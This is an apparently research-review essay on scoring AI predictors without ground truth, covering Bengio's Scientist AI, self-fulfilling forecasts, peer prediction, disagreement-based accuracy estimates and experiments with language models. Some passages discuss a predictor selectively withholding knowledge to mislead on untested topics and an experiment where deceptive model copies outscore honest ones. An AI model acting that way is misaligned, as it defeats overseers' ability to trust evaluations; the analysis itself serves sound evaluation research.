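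Bengio also treats agency as a matter of degree. In his 2025 talk he proposed measuring a system's agency by how unlikely random actions would be to achieve its goal. In the board game Go, if about one move in 100 is good enough at each turn and a player has to make about 100 moves, random play would succeed with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰. That corresponds to about 660 bits of agency. The laws of physics, which favour no outcome, would score zero.

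80,000 Hours told Bengio that non-agency had seemed to be the core of the idea, and he replied that he could have communicated it better. "Non-agentic" describes only the predictor. A developer could still build an agent with it by asking how likely each possible action is to achieve a user's goal without causing harm, and then carrying out the best one. LawZero intends to use the predictor first as a guardrail that blocks other AIs' dangerous actions, and later to build such an agent itself.

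This makes the chess critic largely right about whole systems, but it barely weakens the argument about scoring. A scorer wants a classifier that rates chess moves by their quality. If someone plays the highest-rated moves, the classifier and player together win games, but the ratings are still ratings of quality. They would become strategic only if something other than quality began to influence them, such as the effect of a rating on which move gets played.

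### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can influence what it predicts. Suppose voters trust an AI so much that a candidate's chance of winning becomes 90% if the AI makes her the favourite and 10% if it doesn't. Forecasts of 90% and 10% would then both be correct and have the same expected Brier score, 0.18, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either. Something else will determine which forecast the AI gives. If that is a feature of the network that nobody chose, the AI is in effect picking the winner.

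The 2025 paper suggested asking for predictions about an imagined world where the AI does not exist or has no influence. The chess critic replied that such counterfactual questions basically fail if AI systems collude. The predictions will also be less accurate for the real world, where people will act on them and they do have an influence.

Bengio and colleagues now treat publication as an event whose effects the predictor must estimate. Instead of asking for the candidate's chance of winning, the surrounding software asks what it would be if the published forecast were 10%, 50% or 90%. Each of these questions has one answer. The software then looks for a forecast *q* that would still be correct once published:

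*q* = P(*y* | *x*, publish *q*).

If several values qualify, as 10% and 90% do here, the software must choose by explicit rules, such as preferring the forecast less likely to lead to harm. If none does, it can publish the one that comes closest. The choice is then made in code that people can read and audit, rather than in the network. The method depends on the accuracy of the predictor's answers to the "what if" questions, and Fornasiere and colleagues call ensuring that accuracy an open problem.

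The objection applies to only some of the questions that must be scored without ground truth. Announcing a probability that COVID-19 came from a laboratory cannot change where it came from, and a forecast cannot change how many people would have died under a mandate that was never imposed. But a widely believed forecast of pandemic deaths over the next century might affect how much governments spend on prevention.

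### Knowledge that the answers leave out

A network may contain information that never appears in its answers. Researchers call the problem of extracting this information "eliciting latent knowledge". If a system's reports can differ from what it has worked out internally, we can learn little about its honesty from evidence about the reports.

The Scientist AI would reason through statements in ordinary language, each with its own probability, and users could ask about any of them. Bengio and colleagues accept that this is only a partial solution, because the network could also contain beliefs that no such statement expresses. They instead offer protection against unjustified confidence. They consider cases where the predictor is nearly certain and the posterior is not, for example where the predictor gives a statement more than 95% and the posterior gives it less than 90%. If the predictor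 converges to the posterior on the questions people actually ask, such cases become vanishingly rare with enough computing power. Bengio summarizes this by saying that such a system may withhold knowledge but will not lie.

A score can be valid even if the predictor withholds knowledge. A predictor that reveals less than it knows will give probabilities closer to 50% than it could have, and a valid score will be worse as a result. The score measures the quality of the reports, which is what a user has to rely on. But if the predictor withheld knowledge selectively, so that it was informative on every test question and vague on one untested topic, its score would mislead people about that topic.

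### The developer may still be strategic

Even if a model has no goals, someone chooses which model to submit. Model A was right on 90% of both the ordinary and the trick questions and averaged about 69 points under output agreement. Its developer might also have a version that learned the popular misconceptions and is right on only 10% of the trick questions. This version gets 82 questions right on average instead of 90, but it scores 74 points.

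A developer who wants points will submit the worse model. It earns the same score that model A could have earned by deliberately reversing its answers to the trick questions, although neither model is trying to earn points. The developer's choice of model replaces the model's own strategy, so there is again a choice that a guarantee about incentives can constrain.

Consequence-invariance might not prevent this. It forbids choosing a version because of what its answers bring about after deployment, and comparing a version with old forecasts from a file involves no deployment. The separate requirement that training aim at the posterior would rule out agreement as a goal, but only if the developer follows it. Bengio and colleagues also do not analyse cases where someone engineers the data or the starting assumptions so that the posterior itself serves a purpose. An organiser could make developers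 commit to one version before they see any scores, but a developer with access to similar peers could run the same comparison in private.

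## When does a score without ground truth track accuracy?

The developer in the last example could gain by submitting the worse model because output agreement scored it higher than the better one. Whether that happens depends on the peers, the questions and what someone wants to learn from the score. A claim that a score is statistically valid should therefore specify what the score compares and how much detail it has to get right.

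### What the score has to get right

Most no-ground-truth scoring methods first give each answer a number. Averaging these numbers over questions gives a score for each predictor, which helps in choosing between models. Averaging them over predictors gives a score for each question, which may show where the answers are reliable. Without averaging, the numbers can help in choosing between several answers to one question, as Qiu and colleagues do when they select answers for training.

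A score may be valid for one of these purposes and misleading for another. In the earlier example with 100 questions, output agreement correctly ranked model A above model B. But on the ten trick questions, where the peer is usually wrong, model A's answers are right 69% of the time when they match the peer's and 97% of the time when they don't. Anyone who used agreement to decide which of these answers to believe would favor the ones less likely to be right.

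The other choice is how closely scores must track accuracy. Burrell and Schoenebeck begin with a modest requirement, that scores separate people above the median accuracy from people below it. The AUC (area under the curve) measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen member of the more accurate half outscores a randomly chosen member of the less accurate half. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect separation. A stricter requirement is that scores rank everyone correctly. Kendall's tau measures this as the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A still stricter requirement is that gaps between scores be proportional to gaps in accuracy. Pearson's *r* measures this, and equals 1 when the scores plotted against accuracy form a rising straight line.

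Here are two invented scores for four predictors:

| | 60% accurate | 70% accurate | 80% accurate | 90% accurate | AUC | Kendall's tau | Pearson's *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First score | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Second score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.79 |

Both scores separate the halves perfectly, but the first mixes up the order within each half. The second ranks everyone correctly but greatly exaggerates the best predictor's lead. Burrell and Schoenebeck found a similar problem in simulations of students grading one another's work. One mechanism ranked the graders well but did much worse on Pearson's *r*, because it occasionally gave someone a huge negative payment.

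How closely scores must track accuracy depends on how they are used. In *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, Wang, Liu and Chen (2019) use peer scores to pick roughly the top tenth of forecasters, then average their forecasts. This works if good forecasters tend to rank near the top, even if the exact order is wrong. Weighting each forecast in proportion to its author's score would require the scores to track accuracy more closely.

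All three statistics also depend on which predictors are in the group. If every predictor is between 79% and 81% accurate, even a good score will look poor, because their accuracies hardly differ. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), in which 12 language models grade one another, includes a similar caveat about its results on a mathematics test where most of the models did well.

### Agreement with an independent peer

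Suppose a forecaster is right with probability *a*, a peer is right with probability *q*, and their errors are independent. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the two agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

P(agree) = *aq* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*) = (2*q* − 1)*a* + (1 − *q*).

If the peer is right 80% of the time, the expected agreement rate is 0.6*a* + 0.2, where *a* is the forecaster's accuracy, so each extra percentage point of accuracy adds 0.6 points of agreement. If the peer is guessing, agreement does not depend on the forecaster's accuracy, and if the peer is usually wrong, better forecasters score lower.

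Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, derive this formula and extend it to a forecaster's average agreement with everyone else in a group of *N* people. The expected gap between forecasters *i* and *j* is

(*a*ᵢ − *a*ⱼ) × (*N* − 2)/(*N* − 1) × (2*q̄* − 1),

where *q̄* is the average accuracy of the others. The two forecasters' agreement with each other adds the same amount to both scores, so only the rest of the group can separate them. This explains why Ann (90% accurate) finished just one point ahead of Bob (80%), since the only other member of their group was Cat (60%).

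Kurvers and colleagues then checked the relationship on real decisions, where errors are not fully independent. Average agreement still rose with accuracy among radiologists reading mammograms, dermatologists judging skin lesions, geopolitical forecasters and people guessing which of two cities is larger. The rank correlation was 0.56 for the radiologists and 0.83 or 0.84 for the other groups.

With three independent predictors, agreement can even reveal how accurate each one is. Rearranging the formula gives

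2P(agree) − 1 = (2*a* − 1)(2*q* − 1).

Ann and Bob agree on 74% of questions, Ann and Cat on 58%, and Bob and Cat on 56%, so the left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the two figures that involve Ann and dividing by the third gives 0.64, which is (2*a* − 1)² for Ann. Her accuracy is therefore either 90% or 10%, because three people who were usually wrong could produce the same agreement rates. *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (2023) credits Platanios and colleagues with observing that three agreement rates are enough to find three unknown error rates.

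The calculation depends on the predictors' errors being independent. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) suggests that errors may be nearly independent among advisers who have not communicated, or among algorithms that use different methods or sources of information.

### Which kind of accuracy?

Plain output agreement tracks the share of answers that are correct. Scores that subtract chance agreement, like Dasgupta and Ghosh's, track something slightly different. Let *p* be the share of questions whose true answer is "yes", and let *s* and *t* be the shares that a forecaster gets right when the truth is "yes" and when it is "no". If her errors are independent of the peer's once the truth is fixed, her expected score is

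2*p*(1 − *p*)(*s* + *t* − 1)(*s*′ + *t*′ − 1),

where *s*′ and *t*′ are the peer's shares. Her score therefore depends on the average of *s* and *t*, which statisticians call balanced accuracy. This is why always saying "no" earns nothing, even if "no" is usually correct.

When "yes" and "no" are equally common, balanced accuracy equals ordinary accuracy, so the score ranks forecasters by both. Liu and Wei (2020) prove a result of this kind in *Incentives for Federated Learning* for classifiers scored by correlated agreement. For rare events, balanced accuracy may be the better standard, because a radiologist who never reports cancer will usually be right but will miss every case. Kurvers and colleagues used balanced accuracy to judge the doctors in their study.

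### How many questions a comparison takes

Even when agreement tracks accuracy on average, it can take many questions to tell two good forecasters apart. Suppose one is right 80% of the time and the other 85%, and the peer is right 80% of the time. Their expected agreement rates are 68% and 71%, so a five-point gap in accuracy becomes a three-point gap in scores. Treating the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference over *n* questions is

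√[(0.68 × 0.32 + 0.71 × 0.29)/*n*] ≈ 0.65/√*n*.

The three-point gap equals two standard errors when *n* is about 1,900. Scoring the same forecasters against the true answers would take about 460 questions. Scoring them against a peer who is right 90% of the time would take about 900, and against one who is right 60% of the time, nearly 20,000.

Scoring both forecasters against the same peer's answers to the same questions reduces the 1,900 to about 1,300, because the peer's mistakes then affect both scores. Using many peers helps more. Kurvers and colleagues found that 20 to 30 decisions were enough to identify high performers, but they compared each person with dozens of others, and the people differed widely in skill. They were also trying to find a group of good performers, not to separate two people five points apart.

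Asking a model the same question repeatedly is a poor substitute for asking more questions. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) examined seven open-weight models and found strong correlation between a model's repeated judgments of the same item in every setting. This is a problem for questions that never resolve, because there may be few of them. With 50 questions and a single peer, the standard error in the example is about nine points, three times the gap the score is supposed to detect.

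### When the peers share a mistake

More questions do not help if the peers make the same mistakes as one of the forecasters. Suppose 80% of questions are ordinary and 20% involve a popular misconception. Dan knows a little less than his peers about ordinary questions but usually recognizes the misconceptions, while Eve usually believes them.

| | Peers | Dan | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on ordinary questions | 90% | 80% | 85% |
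| Right on misconception questions | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| Right overall | 73% | 82% | 69% |
| Agreement with a peer | – | 62% | 80.5% |

Within each kind of question, everyone's errors are independent. Dan agrees with a peer on 74% of ordinary questions and 14% of misconception questions, or 62% overall. Eve agrees on 78% and 90.5%, or 80.5% overall. Dan is 13 points more accurate than Eve but scores 18.5 points lower, even though the peers are right well over half the time.

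The simple formula fails here because it uses a single accuracy for each person. When accuracy varies between questions, average agreement is

(2*q̄* − 1)*ā* + (1 − *q̄*) + 2 Cov(*a*, *q*),

where *ā* and *q̄* are the forecaster's and the peer's average accuracy. The covariance is positive if the forecaster tends to be right on the same questions as the peer. The last term takes about three points from Dan's score and adds about 22 to Eve's.

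Asking a million questions would not change these figures, and adding more peers would make the problem worse. The majority of a large group would be right on nearly every ordinary question and wrong on nearly every misconception, so Dan would agree with it 66% of the time and Eve 87%.

Shared mistakes do not always reverse a ranking. In this example, each extra point of accuracy on the ordinary questions adds 0.64 points to a forecaster's score, and each extra point on the misconceptions subtracts 0.18, so someone who improves equally on both still gains. The ranking can reverse when a forecaster's advantage lies mainly in questions that the peers get wrong, which is where a better forecaster would be most useful. Similarly, Kurvers and colleagues found that people who agreed more with others were more accurate on cases where the majority was right, but not on cases where it was wrong.

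Language models are a particular concern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found in one large comparison that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

*Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) proposes a way to detect shared mistakes among four predictors from their answers alone. Any three of them yield an estimate of each one's accuracy, as Ann, Bob and Cat did, so each predictor gets three estimates, one from each trio it belongs to. If the trios give inconsistent estimates, some errors must be correlated. This check can catch two predictors that copy each other.

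Comparing estimates from different trios of predictors cannot reveal a mistake that the whole group shares. If four predictors all reproduce the popular answer, apart from independent slips, the trios will give consistent estimates, but these will measure how often each predictor matches the popular answer. Nothing in the reports distinguishes that answer from the truth. *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (2015) describes a related ambiguity in its own model, where hidden factors as well as the truth influence the answers, and the predictions alone generally cannot determine every unknown.

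### Right answers with the wrong probabilities

A score can rank predictors perfectly by accuracy without measuring calibration. Suppose two forecasters give the same yes-or-no answers and are right 80% of the time, but one always states 80% confidence and the other always states 99%. Their output-agreement scores are identical because the score depends only on which answer they favour. But the second forecaster is badly overconfident and has an average Brier score of 0.39, compared with 0.32 for the calibrated forecaster (lower is better).

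Using the probabilities in the score does not necessarily solve this. If the score is the squared distance from the peers' median, and the peers also state 99% for the same answers, the overconfident forecaster gets a perfect score of zero, while the calibrated one gets a penalty of 0.036. The score measures only how closely a forecaster's confidence matches the group's. As Wang and colleagues explain, surrogate scoring rules avoid the problem if the peers' error rates are known, because they correct for those rates to estimate the proper score a forecast would have received if the outcomes were known. Estimating the rates without outcomes again requires independent errors.

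### When disagreement equals error

Calibration is also central to a 2021 theorem about estimating the accuracy of neural networks without labels (the correct answers to the test questions). Preetum Nakkiran and Yamini Bansal had noticed in 2020 that two networks trained on separate data disagree about as often as each is wrong. This was surprising because two networks that each get 20% of the questions wrong could disagree on anywhere from none to 40% of them.

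*Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) found nearly the same pattern when the networks had the same training data and differed only in random details such as starting values. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, such networks were wrong on 33.7% of test images and disagreed with each other on 30.7%.

They proved that the two rates must be equal, on average over training runs, if the ensemble is calibrated. The ensemble here means all the networks that the training procedure might produce, and its probability for an answer is the share of networks that give it. For yes-or-no questions the proof is short. Take all the questions to which a share *r* of the networks answer "yes". Two randomly chosen networks disagree on such a question with probability

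*r*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)*r* = 2*r*(1 − *r*).

If the ensemble is calibrated, "yes" is true for a share *r* of these questions. A randomly chosen network is wrong with probability 1 − *r* on those questions and *r* on the rest, so its error rate is *r*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)*r*, which is the same expression. If the ensemble is not calibrated, the gap between average disagreement and average error is at most a measure of the ensemble's calibration error.

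The equality need not hold for individual questions. If 80% of the networks say "yes" to each of ten questions, two networks picked at random disagree 32% of the time on each. Calibration means that "yes" is correct for eight of the questions. The error rate is 20% on those eight and 80% on the other two, which averages to 32%. Disagreement therefore gives the right overall error rate but does not identify the two questions that most networks get wrong.

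The theorem does not assume that the networks' errors are independent. For yes-or-no questions, calibration implies that when one network is wrong, another is wrong half the time on average. Networks with rare, independent errors would disagree almost twice as often as each was wrong, while networks with identical errors would never disagree.

### Is the theorem circular?

Kirsch and Gal (2022) objected in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that the argument is circular. To know that disagreement equals error on a new set of questions, one must know that the ensemble is calibrated on them. Checking calibration requires the labels that the method was meant to do without, and anyone who had those labels could count the errors directly.

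They also showed that the theorem follows almost immediately from its assumption of calibration. The disagreement rate is the error implied by the ensemble's own probabilities, and calibration in Jiang and colleagues' sense implies that this error matches the real one on average. Jiang and colleagues accept in their final version that using labels to check calibration would defeat the purpose, though they think calibration may be a safe assumption for data like the training data.

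Kirsch and Gal tested whether calibration holds steady in 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Calibration got worse as they included images on which the networks disagreed more, and it was worse still on a related set of images from a different source. Yet the gap between error and disagreement levelled off, and error rose almost linearly with disagreement. Their objection therefore shows that the theorem cannot certify accuracy on unfamiliar questions, but calibration does not fully explain why error and disagreement remained so closely related.

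Disagreement makes the peers in Dan and Eve's example look much more accurate than they are, because calibration fails. On the misconception questions, two peers disagree only 9.5% of the time, although each is wrong 95% of the time. Over all the questions, they disagree 16% of the time and are wrong 27% of the time. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that its measure of disagreement between independently trained models is twice the variance of the training procedure. A mistake that every trained model makes adds nothing to that variance.

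### Borrowing from questions with known answers

Later work dropped the assumption of calibration and used labels from familiar data instead. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) compared hundreds of networks on familiar images and on images that differed from them, such as by having added fog. In many cases, accuracy on the new images rose linearly with accuracy on the familiar ones, once both were on a suitable scale. In those cases, agreement between pairs of networks on the new images also rose linearly with their agreement on the familiar ones, with nearly the same slope and intercept.

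To estimate a network's accuracy on the new images, a user can first measure agreement on both sets, which takes no labels, and fit a line. The user then measures the network's accuracy on the familiar set, where labels exist, and uses the line to predict its accuracy on the new set. Where the pattern held, the average error of these estimates was at most two percentage points. The pattern was weak for images of cancer tissue and for wildlife photographs from camera traps, but the agreement rates did not form a clear line there either, so a user would have had some warning.

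For forecasting, the familiar set could be near-term questions that have resolved, and the new set could be questions that will never resolve. But the agreement rates might still form a clear line when they no longer track accuracy. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) studied data in which a misleading feature usually accompanies the right answer. When the feature stops being reliable, networks that rely on it make the same errors, so they agree more, and the method systematically overestimates their accuracy. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) also concludes that neither the accuracy line nor the agreement line appears under every kind of change.

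Every method of estimating accuracy without ground truth needs assumptions. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that if two different sets of true answers are both compatible with the labelled data and the new unlabelled questions, some classifier will have a different error rate under each. Any method must give the same estimate in both cases, because the available data are the same, so it will be wrong in at least one of them.

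## How well do these scores track accuracy in practice?

Researchers can test such assumptions only on questions with known answers. They compute the scores without looking at the answers, then check whether more accurate predictors received higher scores. They have done this with students, human forecasters and language models. The results apply to a question that never resolves, such as the origin of COVID-19, only if predictors make similar errors on it.

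### Grading the graders

In some large courses, students grade one another's work and earn credit for grading it well. The teachers can't check every grade, so they need to score the graders without knowing the correct grades. Burrell and Schoenebeck simulated such courses, which let them compare the scores with how accurately the students graded.

Each simulated class had 500 students. For every assignment, each student submitted one piece of work and graded the work of four others. The true grades were between 0 and 10 and averaged 7. Some graders were systematically generous or harsh, and some made less effort, which made their grades noisier. All reported honestly. Burrell and Schoenebeck simulated 50 semesters for each number of assignments from 1 to 15 and compared the graders' scores with the squared distance between their grades and the true ones.

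One of the simplest scores tracked graders' accuracy best. It averages the four grades given to a piece of work and penalises each grader by the squared distance between her grade and that average. With enough assignments, this penalty correlated nearly perfectly with the grader's real error. Output agreement did worse, and most mechanisms with better incentive properties did worse still.

Output agreement loses information on a scale like this, because it treats grades of 7 and 8 as no closer than grades of 0 and 8. Many of the more elaborate mechanisms require estimates of how often each pair of grades occurs together. With 11 possible grades there are 121 pairs, and a single course provides little data for estimating that many frequencies.

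Yuqing Kong's determinant mutual information (DMI) mechanism has an unusually strong guarantee, that honesty is a best strategy whatever the others do, but it gave every student a score of zero because they had graded too little of the same work. DMI divides the work that two students have both graded into two sets, makes a table for each set showing how often each pair of grades occurs, and multiplies the determinants of the two tables. With 11 possible grades, a table's determinant is zero unless its set contains at least 11 pieces of work. Students who graded four pieces per assignment had far fewer in common. Burrell and Schoenebeck had to change the setting considerably to get nonzero scores, and DMI still did not measure quality particularly well.

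Distance from the consensus has no such guarantee, and students could easily manipulate it. In simulated classes of 100, Burrell and Schoenebeck replaced one student's honest grades with strategic ones and recorded how many places she gained in the ranking. "Hedging", which means moving every grade halfway towards the average of 7, raised her rank substantially, however many classmates also did it. Giving everyone a 10 raised her rank when most of the class did the same.

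But hedging also makes the grades more accurate, whereas giving everyone a 10 provides the teacher with no information. True grades in the simulation have a variance of 2.1, and an honest grade has a mean squared error of roughly 2.3. A hedged grade's error is half the sum of two roughly unrelated errors, so its mean squared error is about (2.1 + 2.3)/4 = 1.1, about half that of an honest grade. Hedging counts as manipulation only because the theory defines truthfulness as reporting the signal.

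Burrell and Schoenebeck improved the trade-off by adding a statistical model of the graders, which assumes that each grader has a constant bias and a certain reliability and estimates both from the grades alone. This model differed from the one that generated the simulated grades, just as it would differ from how real graders behave. Two mechanisms using its probabilities mostly measured quality better than output agreement did. With one of them, strategic grading essentially never raised a student's rank.

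That mechanism is the log-ratio score with an extra penalty term. The version that estimated its probabilities directly from the grades measured quality less accurately than output agreement did, so a log-ratio score's accuracy depends heavily on where its probabilities come from.

The results were similar, though noisier, in four real semesters of an algorithms course at Northwestern University. Each semester, 49 to 94 students gave about 1,600 to 4,100 grades in total. The five best scores were the same as in the simulation: distance from the consensus, with and without the grader model, output agreement, and the two improved mechanisms. The comparison may make distance from the consensus look better than it is, because the "true" grades came partly from an algorithm that used the students' grades.

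Teachers have good reason to accept a slightly worse measure when they expect students to game the system, but they would gain nothing by accepting one when the graders don't respond to their scores.

### Picking out good forecasters

Wang and colleagues tested five peer scores, including DMI and correlated agreement, on 14 sets of human forecasts. Seven sets came from two long forecasting contests and seven from experiments at MIT. Each set had 50 to 122 yes-or-no questions and 20 to 3,086 forecasters. On yes-or-no questions, DMI needs only two-by-two tables, so it no longer gives everyone zero.

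All five scores favoured better forecasters. The 5% of people with the highest peer scores had an average Brier score (lower is better) of about 0.30, compared with about 0.45 for everyone. The scores were still far from perfect for judging individuals. When Wang and colleagues listed the top 30% under each score, about half the names appeared on all five lists. Of those people, about 60% were in the top 30% by accuracy, twice the share that random selection would give.

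Averaging only the high scorers' probabilities improved the group's forecasts, giving a Brier score of 0.22 or 0.23 across the 14 sets, compared with 0.29 for averaging everyone's. On one contest's questions, selecting people by peer score worked as well as selecting them by their true Brier scores.

The benefit varied a lot between sets. These are the results for the seven MIT experiments when correlated agreement picked the forecasters:

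| Questions the majority got right | Brier score, averaging everyone | Brier score, averaging high scorers |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| 61% | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| 62% | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| 68% | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 72% | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 74% | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| 76% | 0.35 | 0.13 |

Selection worked best where the majority was right on about three-quarters of questions. In the set where the majority was right on 62%, the high scorers did worse than someone who always said 50%, which scores 0.5. The 58% set does not fit this pattern, so the majority's overall accuracy does not fully explain the results. The groups were also small, with 20 to 51 people, and the method kept only ten forecasters per question.

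Selection helped least in the contest where people had answered the fewest questions, about 28 to 37 each. In one of that contest's three sets, selection made the average slightly worse. This is unsurprising because it takes many questions to tell two good forecasters apart.

Unlike in the peer-grading study, none of the five scores was clearly better than the others, even though their incentive guarantees differ. This is probably because yes-or-no questions leave far fewer frequencies to estimate, so there was enough data for the more elaborate scores.

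One of the five is the proxy scoring rule, which Jens Witkowski and colleagues proposed in 2017. It scores each forecast against an estimate of the event's probability, built from the forecasts themselves. If *p* is a forecast, *q* the real chance of the event and *Y* the estimate, and *Y* is right on average, then the expected squared distance is

(*p* − *q*)² + Var(*Y*).

The variance is the same for everyone scored against the same estimate, so a noisy but unbiased estimate still ranks forecasters correctly over enough questions. A biased estimate may rank them incorrectly, because if it is too high by *b* on average, the penalty also includes −2*b*(*p* − *q*), which favours people whose forecasts are also too high. Witkowski and colleagues recommended using the average forecast as the estimate, moved towards 0 or 1 because averages tend to be too close to 0.5.

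Reciprocal scoring also uses other people's forecasts in place of the outcome, but the main evidence for it comes from a randomized experiment. Karger and colleagues randomly assigned some forecasters to predict other people's forecasts and others to predict outcomes under a proper scoring rule. The two groups were equally accurate, and both were more accurate than a control group. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that, under reciprocal scoring, forecasters who expect everyone else to aim for accuracy can best match them by being accurate too.

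This result is useful to anyone who has to motivate human forecasters. But it compares groups working under different incentives, so it does not show that the people with the best reciprocal scores were the most accurate. The incentive would not improve the forecasts of a model that predicts the same thing under any scoring rule, so all that would matter is how well the scores rank forecasters by accuracy.

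Wang and colleagues caution against using peer scores when forecasters talk to each other first, or when they are machines trained on similar data with similar methods, as most language models are.

### Ranking language models

In 2022, Baek and colleagues tested their "agreement on the line" method on networks that sort pictures into fixed classes, using a familiar set of labelled pictures. Language models write their answers in free text, often on subjects with no comparable labelled set.

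Qiu and colleagues tested the log-ratio score on three versions of Llama 3.1, Meta's open-weight language model, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The models answered 37,079 questions in 85 domains, from mathematics to law, usually with several hundred words of reasoning. To supply the probabilities for the score, another model, Mistral-7B, estimated how likely one Llama model's answer was with and without seeing another's. Qiu and colleagues used the questions' known correct answers only to check the results.

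The largest model tended to score highest and the smallest lowest, but size is only a rough guide to quality. The correlation between each model's average score in a domain and its accuracy there was 0.50 overall. It was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology and 0.75 in physics, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that the score discriminates better in scientific subjects because models' starting beliefs differ less there. Popular misconceptions could also explain the negative figure for general knowledge, since a model that avoids them becomes worse at predicting what the other models will say.

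The Llama models' scores tracked accuracy reasonably well in technical subjects, even though nobody had trained the models to maximise the score. The incentive theorem doesn't explain this result. Qiu and colleagues remark that, from the theory alone, one would expect the score to work only on models trained to maximise it. The result is direct evidence that a score can be valid for predictors whose behaviour the incentives did not shape.

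However, the result depends on the peers. In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues told some of the four copies of an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers. When one copy was deceptive, the honest copies scored higher. When two or three were deceptive and Mistral-7B supplied the probabilities, the deceptive copies scored higher. When a much smaller model, with 360 million parameters, supplied the probabilities, the honest copies still scored higher with two deceptive copies, but the results were mixed with three.

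Qiu and colleagues explain the smaller model's success by comparing it to a juror. An honest witness helps much more than a dishonest one when the juror cannot solve the case without testimony, but a juror who could solve it alone learns little from either. This may be why weak models sometimes did better than strong ones at supplying the probabilities, but a dishonest majority is still a problem.

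### Judging single answers

The log-ratio score was much worse at identifying which individual answers were right. In a separate test with models of up to 8 billion parameters, Qiu and colleagues found correlations between score and correctness of −0.16 to 0.19, depending on which model supplied the probabilities. Asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly gave a correlation of 0.24.

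They say that the figures are low partly because an answer is either right or wrong, while the score can take any value. This effect is real but usually too small to explain such low figures. If the scores followed a bell curve, half the answers were right, and every right answer scored higher than every wrong one, the correlation would still be 0.80. The effect also doesn't explain negative correlations.

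Many developers use a simpler signal, how often a model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) audited this signal using 265,000 answers that 53 graduate students collected from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The students asked each question 50 times. Some questions came from GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, and others from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

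The most common answer was more likely to be right when more of a model's answers agreed, but the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59. The largest model had the weakest correlation on both tests, although it was also the most consistent on GPQA. On 77% of GPQA questions, at least 80% of its answers agreed, and the agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Its most common answer was wrong on 52% of all GPQA questions, so high agreement lowered the chance of an error by only four percentage points. For the mid-sized model, high agreement lowered it from 48% to 36%.

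Some of the agreement on GPQA was about the option letters rather than the science. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, the mid-sized model settled on the same answer content every time for only 35% of them. Its accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, though those figures are uncertain because there were so few questions.

Agreement between samples can also be a weaker signal of accuracy than a model's stated confidence. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 100 trivia questions with two families of models. A randomly chosen right answer had a 94% to 96% chance of outranking a wrong one on stated confidence, but only a 77% to 79% chance on agreement with three further samples. Part of the difference may come from using only three samples, which allows just four possible agreement scores and produces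 many ties. More worryingly, all three samples supported the wrong answer in six of the models' 17 errors.

Stated confidence is not always better than agreement, though. In Ding's comparison on 50 GPQA questions, agreement had a rank correlation of 0.31 with correctness and stated confidence had one of 0.21, but the estimates were too uncertain to say which was better.

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) asked in *Consensus is Not Verification* whether pooling many answers could replace checking them. They took 25 answers per question from each of five open-weight models with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters. The yes-or-no questions covered facts, common sense, expert knowledge and events after the models' training data ended. Combining the answers was not reliably more accurate than taking a single one. On the factual questions, majority voting raised one model's accuracy from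 74% to 80%. On the common-sense questions, it lowered accuracy for three of the four models tested.

On the 100 forecasting questions, every method was right about half the time. This is discouraging for the use of polling to extract hidden foresight, but it provides little evidence about whether agreement can identify good forecasters. The models were all close to guessing, so there were hardly any differences in accuracy for a score to detect.

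An answer is "surprisingly popular" if it receives more votes than the voters predict. In theory, such an answer can reveal a well-informed minority. But in the paper's most striking result, choosing the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time on 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. On the other tests, the opposite answer was right about half the time. An appendix describes a large gain on Humanity's Last Exam from choosing the surprisingly popular answer, but this must be a mistake, because in the results for individual models, this rule got only 8% to 29% of those questions right.

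This is less surprising given that the models' individual answers to those questions were right only 10% to 28% of the time. Reversing every answer would have been right 72% to 90% of the time. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the surprisingly popular rule cannot correct a group that is nearly always wrong, but weak evidence of anything special about the rule itself.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested whether models agree even when there is no right answer by giving them 10,000 strings of random characters and telling them to choose A, B, C or D. Agreement between models' choices, measured by Cohen's kappa, reached 0.35. Kappa already adjusts for each model's overall preference for certain letters, so some models must have been reacting to the strings in similar ways. On real questions, the same tendency could produce agreement unrelated to the truth.

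### Why the results differ

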